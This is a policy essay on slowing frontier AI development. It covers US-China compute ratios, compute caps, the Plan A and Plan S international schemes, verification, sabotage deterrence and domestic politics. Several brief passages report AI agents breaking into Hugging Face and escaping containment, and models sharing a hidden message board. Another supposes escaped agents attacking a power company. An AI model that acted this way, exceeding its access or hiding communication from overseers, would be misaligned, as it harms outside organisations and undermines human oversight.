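Many opponents of a slowdown believe that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work, would gain power that no rival could match. If AI were already improving itself by then, a lead of a few months might grow too quickly for anyone else to close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version of this view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

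People who mainly fear losing control of AI also have reason to object to a pause by the United States alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide halt, but estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The most capable AI would then be as dangerous as before, and Americans would have less say in how carefully its makers handled it.

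A slowdown could also weaken the American position in negotiations. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States has defended its advantage in compute and one in which Chinese companies have caught up. It thinks the United States is more likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it has kept that advantage. If so, giving up part of the lead would make a safety agreement harder to reach.

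All of this assumes that China is also racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to build it, and that an American sprint to get there first could provoke China into racing. They add that a race could lead to war, and that both countries could lose control of what they build. They may be right about China's intentions, but intentions can change quickly, so any limit the United States adopts should be one it could accept even if China were racing.

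### What nine times the compute can buy

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without unacceptable risk to its national security. He assumes the safety case for pacing and considers only the security question. In his view, the country's real advantage is its compute, which is about nine times China's and several years ahead, rather than its research lead of a few months.

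If China's total compute is 1 unit, the United States has 9. Under a 15 percent cap, the amounts available for capabilities research would be:

| Who does the research | Units of compute |
|---|---|
| All American developers together | 1.35 |
| One of four equal American companies | 0.34 |
| China, using half its compute | 0.50 |
| China, using all its compute | 1.00 |

The United States as a whole would still do more research than China, even if China served no customers. But rival companies keep their discoveries secret, so four of them will often spend compute on the same experiments. Each would have only about a third of the compute that a single Chinese project could use with every chip in China. In reality, each would have even less, because other companies own some of the American compute.

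The total is also sensitive to the nine-to-one estimate. With a 15 percent cap, American research compute exceeds all of China's compute only if the ratio is above 6.7. Astral Codex Ten puts the ratio at 10 and Wang at about 7. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4. At that ratio, the cap would leave American developers with 0.96 units of research compute to China's one unit of total compute.

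Research speed rises more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If both labs now spend 64 percent of their compute on capabilities research, like the company in Dean and Larsen's example, capping only the American lab at 15 percent would leave it with 0.82 times its rival's research compute. By Parrack's ratio, it would work about 10 percent more slowly than its rival. It would then take about five years to lose a six-month lead. A cap of 18 percent would give the two labs roughly equal research compute.

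Parrack also argues that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China, even if Chinese models were equally capable. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, Parrack calculates that the United States would have about 17 times as much left over for deployment. This assumes only one American research effort of that size. If four American companies each matched the Chinese total, the United States would have about 14 times as much left over. This advantage would matter much less if the Chinese models were clearly better, because nine copies of a model that can't find a flaw in a power grid's software may be less useful than one copy of a model that can.

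Parrack also doubts that pushing for maximum speed gives developers the fastest progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. This is a good argument for better containment but a weaker one for a compute cap, since cutting research compute by a factor of four would cause far longer delays than these setbacks did.

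### How the advantage could disappear

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument might fail. The most obvious is that China could pool its compute while American companies stayed divided. Chinese companies are currently divided too, and much poorer. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

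If the Chinese government ordered a merger, a single project with half of China's compute would, by Parrack's ratio, do research about 1.2 times as fast as each of the four capped American companies. With all of China's compute, it would be about 1.7 times as fast. If it started six months behind, it would catch up in nearly three years with half the compute and in about 14 months with all of it. These figures show only roughly how much pooling matters, because they leave out copying and the help that better models give to research.

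If Chinese developers merged into a single project with half the country's chips, the United States could respond by raising the cap. Each of the four companies would need to use about 22 percent of its compute for research to match that project. Such a merger would be hard to hide, because staff would move and data centres would change hands, so American lawmakers could specify it in advance as a reason to raise the cap.

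The advantage also depends on export controls, which keep China from getting the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, will still be trying to catch up in 2027 and 2028, and that China will probably still rely partly on smuggled chips.

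AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary on the current export rules, under which the best chip China may buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to build their own. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that the controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

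If the controls failed and the American advantage fell to 4.5 to 1, a 15 percent cap would leave American developers with a combined 0.68 units. The cap would have to double to restore their position. A domestic slowdown could even add to the pressure to loosen the controls, because chipmakers would have more reason to ask for permission to sell to China if American developers bought fewer chips.

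The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the thinking behind the controls, a common American belief that the contest is zero-sum and that whoever first reaches human-level AI wins. The controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips. This is mainly a long-run problem for pacing, since Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

Finally, the United States could lose its lead by accident. A Chinese developer might keep its best model secret, and the American government might need months to detect the progress, agree that it was real, and let American companies speed up. If that took five months, a six-month lead would leave a margin of only one month. A compute cap is at least quick to reverse, because the chips are already running and only need to be switched to different work.

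The AI Futures Project relies on the option of speeding up again, which it argues the United States could do if Chinese dominance became imminent. But the United States would then be sprinting when models were most dangerous and both sides were most afraid. It would be safer to relax the limit in steps as the measured lead shrank, starting well before the lead disappeared.

### Why slower American models could slow China

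Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind, but thinks it would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because it would have no newer American models to distil and fewer new American algorithms to use. If both estimates are right, copying now lets China advance 1.5 to 3 times as fast as it could alone.

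A cap would have less effect than a halt because new American models would still appear, only later. If a waiting period covered only internal use, a Chinese company posing as a customer could distil a new model at once and use the result for its own research, while the American researchers who built the original had to wait. This is another reason to consider a waiting period that also covers outside users.

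Theft would help China even more than distillation. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another country can steal a model's weights overnight, and notes that frontier developers are not on track to stop a determined government. The AI Futures Project argues that racing to superhuman AI under these conditions could give it to China almost immediately. If developers used a slower period to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead when it reached superhuman AI. A law that slowed developers down should require these security improvements, because the larger lead depends on them.

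Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and no American law can recall a file that people have already copied. Even if American companies slowed down, criminals everywhere could still use the best published Chinese model. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. An American developer might also get around a waiting period by using a Chinese model for research, unless the law covered other companies' models.

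These models weaken the argument about national power less. Whoever downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and most of the chips are in the United States. American researchers can also test a published model and learn from it, so it can't give China a secret lead. A Chinese company that stopped publishing its best work would be more worrying for American planners.

### Plan A and Plan S

Even on a generous reading of the compute argument, the United States has limited time. Lifland, who wants many years of slower progress, would therefore base an international slowdown on one of two existing plans, Plan A or Plan S. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in 2026 as part of the longer scenario *AI 2040*. Plan S is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

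| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The pace at which frontier AI improves | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| Who joins | The United States, China and other countries | The same, under a council led by the United States and China |
| How countries check | Public research, and data centres altered so that they can only run finished models | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers |
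| What happens after a breach | Both sides lose their compute if the deal collapses | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then forcible disruption |
| How the limits loosen | Safety cases could govern further progress | After researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years |

Plan A allows AI to keep improving at a controlled pace. Its most unusual feature is total research transparency, under which everyone would have to publish all AI research. Countries could then check what their rivals were working on, and companies would gain little from paying for discoveries their competitors could read.

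The plan's main weakness is the compute that builds up unused while countries hold back. The AI Futures Project warns that this compute could make AI progress extremely fast once a deal dissolved. Its answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat that both sides would lose their chips if the deal broke down. This removes the reward for breaking the deal only if each government believes the other would carry out the threat.

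Plan S is closer to a halt. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the plan would rule out another training run of that size. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

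To enforce the limit, member countries would move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could therefore keep up to 16 chips on its own premises without being able to train a model close to the frontier.

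Better algorithms would slowly undo this. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in about three weeks. Plan S therefore also prohibits research towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and protected whistleblowers.

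This is the most objectionable part of the plan, because it requires governments to watch scientists and suppress ideas. Scher and colleagues dislike it too, but see no other way to keep home computers from eventually becoming dangerous. They accept that under Plan S the United States would lose its technological lead, sensitive information could leak, and an authoritarian government could abuse the new powers. But they argue that leaving superintelligence to a handful of company executives would concentrate power far more.

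Scher and colleagues thought their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They wanted development to stop before models could substantially automate AI research, since after that point governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how developers train new ones. Anthropic now says that AI is dramatically speeding up the company's research, so a version of Plan S signed today would probably need these more intrusive controls from the beginning.

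The United States and China could not make either plan work alone for long. Scher and colleagues think that if only those two countries halted, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and keeping export controls mainly for those that refuse.

### How two governments could check each other

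Unlike a domestic auditor, a foreign inspector cannot rely on courts, or on employees who may report a company that falsifies its compute disclosures. A government can also hide a whole data centre or tamper with the monitoring equipment. The AI Futures Project expects the two countries to have trouble even agreeing on auditors.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. A country can watch for large data centres by satellite, trace chip sales and recruit informants without asking anyone. These methods should find the biggest sites, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing.

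Inspectors need access to the building for that. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas serving customers needs less traffic between chips, so a device that taps the network could help distinguish the two. The AI Futures Project also proposes retrofitting data centres so that they can only run finished models. Even then, a model that appears to be serving customers could be producing training data for later use, so inspectors would also need some evidence of who the customers are.

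Chips hidden from inspectors are the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. At the rate used above, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days and one of 10^26 in less than ten months. They would draw roughly 14 megawatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary industrial site. Plan S therefore requires governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones, using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and intelligence.

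Much of this technology is unfinished. If the two governments wanted an agreement tomorrow, the AI Futures Project thinks each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, because neither could prove what its chips were doing. Developing network taps and tamper-resistant monitoring now would make a later agreement much less disruptive, without committing anyone to sign one.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

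Some strategists would rely on threats instead of inspections. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. It would first spy on the project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks, and if necessary attack its data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should dare to seek dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

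Deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects is attractive because it requires no treaty or trust. The main objection is that nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable, while AI progress isn't. Recursive self-improvement is gradual, so it is unclear when an attack would be justified, and each government would be tempted to set the threshold just beyond its own current work. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge what it can do. A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that posed no threat.

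An attack might also fail, because a developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and bombs can't destroy an algorithm that researchers already understand. If the attack succeeded, the victim might retaliate with ordinary weapons. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack even when the fear is unfounded.

Sabotage makes more sense as a last resort within an agreement. Plan S allows member countries to disrupt a project by other means if diplomacy and sanctions fail. Its fixed limit of 10^24 operations and its inspectors would make it clearer to everyone what counted as a breach, and deterrence on its own lacks that clarity.

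### What the two governments have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to warn each other about accidents through a new channel for handling incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

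If agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning over the hotline could stop them from retaliating. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a shared definition of a serious incident, either side could choose not to report incidents that embarrassed it.

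Bessent announced before the next summit that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods may be more useful for pacing than the hotline, because a future limit on capability would require both countries to measure capability the same way. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

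On November 19 in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The only specific commitment Bessent described was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Nothing the two leaders have announced so far would slow the development of any AI model. They plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

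China is officially more open to international rules than Trump is, though not clearly more open to a slowdown. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement of the September deal by China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives equal place to AI's risks and benefits. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity. China then called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

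These statements fit China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which calls for human control of AI and objects to countries forming blocs to hold back others' AI development. That objection is aimed at measures like the American chip controls. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of this commits China to a pause or a limit on compute.

A Chinese negotiator would therefore probably ask for better access to chips, the advantage that lets the United States slow down without falling behind. The United States could offer to sell China more chips on condition that they go only to data centres that inspectors can monitor. This offer is less attractive while Chinese companies are ordering few of the chips they can already get, but it might become more so if the latest controls work.

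### Domestic limits first, or a treaty first

People who want a treaty first argue that domestic limits alone can't gain enough time. The AI Futures Project estimates that these limits could gain at most a year or so if China didn't follow, whereas an international agreement might gain years or even decades. Slowing down before there is an agreement may also weaken a country's bargaining position. If China can already count on American restraint, it has less reason to accept inspectors.

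The case for starting with domestic limits is that they need only one government's consent. They would also provide practice in auditing compute and give other countries some evidence that the United States is serious. Amodei puts global coordination last among his three steps, though the order isn't strict. Dean and Larsen want to use the year their compute cap might gain to put Plan A or Plan S into effect.

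The history of arms control offers some support to both sides. The first Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic weapons began in November 1969 and took 30 months to produce an agreement, more than twice as long as the delay that Dean and Larsen expect from their cap. But in July 1963, after years of failed negotiations, diplomats in Moscow settled the terms of a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. They managed it by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. A first AI agreement might likewise have to start with what each country can check from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres.

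Both arguments can be right if the domestic limit is conditional. The United States could adopt a cap mild enough to preserve its lead, announce in advance which Chinese actions would lead it to loosen the cap, and offer to tighten it if China accepted a comparable limit and inspections. China would gain tighter limits on the United States by agreeing, and the United States could start without waiting for an agreement. The cap would have to be milder than a full pause, because a country that had already paused could only offer to stay paused.

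Lifland would go further and pause immediately. If talks failed, the fallback would be Plan B, in which the United States slowly resumes development while looking for ways to slow China down. An immediate pause would use up the lead faster than a cap would, so a government that had misjudged its lead would have less time to recover. Someone who expects fully automated AI research within months may reasonably accept that risk, but if it is five years away, there is time to start with a cap and see whether China matches it.

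## Winning and keeping political support

A limit on AI research, whether purely American or agreed with China, may need years to work, so it must survive changes of government, opposition from companies that lose money because of it, and long periods when nothing goes visibly wrong.

### What voters want and how much they care

In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of US adults published in October 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half attached that much importance to promoting innovation,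 and slightly fewer to competing with China. Politicians who oppose a slowdown because of China are therefore relying on a concern that ranks fairly low with the public.

The poll question was only about the speed of AI, not any particular way of slowing it. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to a law that delays a better medical model or lets a Chinese company catch up. A poll that described a compute cap and its drawbacks would better indicate how a real bill would fare.

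Voters also care more about other issues. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were their top priorities in a Gallup poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy also came first in a Pew Research Center survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In another AP-NORC survey, living costs ranked "well ahead" of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). A member of Congress who ignores the 64 percent probably risks few votes.

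However, few Americans in the October poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so bills could still draw sponsors from both. That could change quickly. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and if Trump's supporters come to see pacing as Amodei's cause, many who now worry about the speed of AI development may come to oppose pacing.

Trust is a harder problem. The Federation of American Scientists cites a Pew report from February 2026 in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Many people evidently want the government to control AI but doubt that it can.

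People feel most strongly about the parts of AI they can see. EconoTimes mentions a separate poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in February that candidates in both parties were presenting AI as a fight over jobs and corporate power. In his June essay, Amodei called hostility to data centres largely an outlet for wider economic fears. If he is right, the easiest coalition to build would oppose data centres and layoffs, and its members may not care how a developer allocates its chips.

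### Money on both sides

Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei promised in June that Anthropic would also put "substantial financial backing" behind its proposals on model testing and job losses.

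On these figures, the opponents of strict rules began with about five times as much money, but neither figure is a total for the midterms. The effect of the money is also hard to measure. Political groups often back candidates who would have won anyway, so a high success rate is weak evidence that their spending worked. Congress had passed no limit on frontier AI by the election, but it hadn't passed one before the groups started spending either. A legislator dropping or weakening a bill after a group threatened to spend against them would be better evidence.

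The industry is divided. The leading developers endorsed the employees' July statement on pacing, while other companies were organising against limits on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* describes a letter that 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, sent to Washington that month. Jensen Huang of Nvidia linked to it in his first post on X.

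The details of a limit affect who will pay to fight it. A compute cap that lets developers keep buying chips and selling AI to customers should worry Nvidia less than a ban on new data centres. A rule on model releases that covers open models gives dozens of smaller companies a reason to join the opposition.

### Pressure from employees

A few thousand people build frontier AI, and their employers would struggle to replace them. Events in September suggest they have some influence. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by 2030. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Amodei's call to slow down followed within days. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants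 calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* connects the resignation to the executives' sudden change of tone, though Amodei gave other reasons for his own change.

By November the worry had spread. Axios reported on November 24 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

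Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That could be the worst option for pacing, because research would continue while outsiders knew less about the company's progress. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Pressure from employees is an unreliable substitute for law. Many employees own shares whose value depends on their company staying ahead, the most worried tend to leave, and those who remain may speak less freely after the dismissals at OpenAI. Employees are more useful as witnesses, because a legislator who hears from a company's own researchers that its best models are hard to control has better grounds for acting than any poll can give.

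### What incidents have led to so far

Incidents get politicians' attention. Civitas Institute reports that after signs of a leap in AI's hacking ability in the spring of 2026, the White House began to consider reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a process like the one for approving new drugs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, voters were asking about AI too. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) recounts a meeting in suburban New Jersey at which neighbours questioned their congresswoman about "recursively self-improving" machines. One meeting is weak evidence of national opinion, but the phrase was rarely heard outside the industry a year earlier.

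The break-in also led OpenAI to discover a worse problem. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company had for months been training models that shared what amounted to a message board. People who had thought developers were supervising their models closely had reason to change their minds.

Yet the federal response to these events has mostly been voluntary. The idea of a drug-style approval process became the June order, which lets companies decline to take part. Basu describes September's accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far, but it has no legal force. The only binding federal measure was the letter that made Anthropic withdraw two models, and the government cancelled it after 18 days. The incidents in 2026 created an opportunity to act, but Congress had no finished bill ready to pass.

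An older case shows how much a ready bill matters. A reform of American drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and the reform became law by the following June. The deaths persuaded Congress to pass the bill and to add an important requirement that manufacturers show a drug was safe before selling it, but most of the law had already been written.

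Without such a draft, people use whatever law already exists, such as export controls against a chatbot. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare this to the quick patches programmers use to meet a deadline, which make later changes harder.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

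A court can act without waiting for Congress, but it is poorly suited to setting the pace of AI development. A judge would have to decide which models count as "most advanced", who would check compliance and when work could resume, under a law written for dishonest or unfair business practices. An order would also bind only the defendants. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives to stop talking publicly about the dangers, and their warnings have been one of the main causes of political concern.

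### Leicht's case for having a design ready

Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI soon, either because progress alarms them or because harmful incidents continue. If nobody can offer them a clever way to do it, he thinks they will choose a crude one. They might shut down a lab or two, ban new models, order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, or call in the chief executives and tell them that recursive self-improvement is now illegal.

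The events of 2026 only partly support this. The June letter to Anthropic was as crude as anything on Leicht's list, but Washington more often responded to alarming events by asking for promises. Without a good design, a government may be as likely to do too little as too much.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez already sponsor one crude proposal, a moratorium on data centres. The forum post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that Leicht's earlier article attacking the idea relied on assertion and name-calling, and offered only transparency, audits and unspecified "surgical" measures as alternatives. His November article is a better answer because it at least describes the mechanisms he would prefer.

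Dean and Larsen's example shows the problems with a moratorium. If a moratorium froze the company's compute at 100 units, the company could keep using 64 of them for capabilities research. A 15 percent cap would hold that research below 64 units for about 22 months, even if the company's total compute kept growing at the recent rate. The moratorium would therefore restrict capabilities research less than the cap during those months and more afterwards. Unlike the cap, it would also stop the company from adding capacity for its customers.

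Leicht's other argument addresses people who dislike regulation. He writes that techno-optimists should most fear a full crackdown, in which the state comes close to nationalising AI or decides who may build and use it. This becomes more likely if AI advances so fast that politicians panic. A modest speed limit now could prevent such a crackdown. It would also give companies time to defend themselves against each new model's abilities, which would reduce the need for other rules.

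A few accelerationists have begun to make similar arguments. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) sums up the argument as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht sees a hint of it even in David Sacks, who doubts that recursive self-improvement is what others say it is and would prefer companies to spend their compute on great products. Sacks has not endorsed a limit, but a rule reserving a minimum share of compute for customers would require roughly what he recommends, and legislators could present it to his allies as a pro-product policy.

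The argument that accepting a speed limit on AI development helps avoid a crackdown persuades only people who think a crackdown is likely. An investor who thinks politicians will keep asking for promises would expect the limit to lose them money without sparing them anything worse.

### Whether limits protect the biggest companies

Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against technology monopolies, thinks AI companies are frightened of each other. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that a company that has spent billions on a model loses them as soon as a rival releases a better one. The companies could escape this only by agreeing to stop competing. He says that would be "incredibly, fantastically illegal" and would leave the market to Chinese open models, which he says are just four months behind. He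 thinks fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to let the companies collude and to protect them from Chinese competition.

Others share the suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but observes that it was not strong enough to make Anthropic delay its share sale. OpenAI did postpone its sale. According to Basu, Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions".

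Ben Horowitz, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, makes the same charge from the other side of the political spectrum. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he defends open models as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a few labs came to dominate. His firm invests in AI companies, so, like the labs, it has a stake in the outcome.

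Doctorow may be right about the companies' motive, but a slowdown can be good policy even if they profit from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that both slow down earn more and also spare everyone else a disaster. The profit is still a good reason to keep the companies from writing the terms. Doctorow also describes a market in which nobody can stop spending for fear of being overtaken, and this fairly describes the race that pacing is meant to slow.

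How far a limit protects incumbents depends on its design. SB 27's cap exempts startups, but a safety gate on release is more likely to do what Horowitz fears. Because nobody can recall published weights, assessors would have to be stricter with open models than with those that stay on a company's servers. Legislators who want support from the open-source camp could start by limiting research compute and leave the publication of weights for a separate law.

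### Whether limits give the state too much power

To enforce a cap, officials need to know what every large developer is working on and be able to stop it. The same knowledge and power could help a government take control of the technology or punish a company it dislikes. Saeri and colleagues found that experts still saw a greater than 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power by late 2030, even if governments and companies adopted practical safeguards.

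Amodei takes this danger seriously while asking for more regulation. He writes that powerful AI could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy", because a fully automated drone army might obey illegal orders that human soldiers would refuse, and an AI system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from data already available. He also stresses that somebody could seize power this way very quickly or in secret.

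The best reply to the objection that controlling AI would concentrate power is that slower development and outside inspection should make a seizure of power harder, if speed and secrecy are what make one possible. Courts and legislatures would have longer to react. Leaving AI alone would not disperse power either, because a few companies already hold most of the power over AI.

The reply works only if the limits also bind the state. A law that held back Anthropic and OpenAI but exempted a military project would give the government the most advanced AI in the country. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that this is hard to prevent because Congress cannot foresee every choice officials will make about their own AI systems, and it would be unwise to trust the executive branch to govern itself. At a minimum, a pacing law should count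 the government's research compute and give someone outside the executive branch the right to inspect it.

Emergency powers need particular care because legislators can keep renewing them. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with expiry dates on several of its surveillance powers, then renewed most of them for years. A rule with a fixed number, such as a percentage cap, is a better safeguard than an expiry date alone because it leaves officials little room for favouritism.

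### Laws that take longer than a model

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of product the original text barely covered. California is faster, but SB 27 would take effect about 13 months after its introduction if it passed as an ordinary bill. If the best models kept improving at their recent rate, they would gain about 15 points on Epoch's index in that time. Amodei worried in June that even the government's early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

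Regular reporting has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Leicht asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

Legislators could decide the aim and let an agency adjust the numbers. SB 27 would do this through California's emergency office. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, which could adjust the numbers nationally. That agency would need explicit authority, because the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress for regulations of great economic importance since 2022. Setting it up would also take time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and Dean and Larsen expect their cap to gain only a year.

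Legislators can instead write the adjustment into the law, so that a limit tightens automatically when a measurement passes a set threshold. This avoids a new vote, but the measurement has to be hard to dispute. Suppose the cap fell from 15 to 10 percent once AI had doubled the pace of a company's progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to that threshold but very uncertain, so the company and the regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it had been passed and end up in court. Counting disclosed break-ins would be simpler, but it would punish companies for disclosing them.

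Total compute is a better trigger because it is easier to audit. Each time a developer's compute doubled, a law could halve the percentage it may use for capabilities research. The amount of compute allowed for research would then stay the same however many chips the company bought. For dangers that no formula covers, the law could let an agency stop a model for 30 days and require court approval for any extension.

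### Paying the people who lose

Limits last longer when the people they hurt also have something to gain from keeping them. In 2004 Congress ended tobacco quotas, which dated from the 1930s, by having cigarette companies pay growers about $10 billion. A pacing law would hurt investors, construction workers and towns that had counted on taxes from a new data centre. A cap that still lets companies build and serve customers would leave fewer of these people to compensate than a full pause would.

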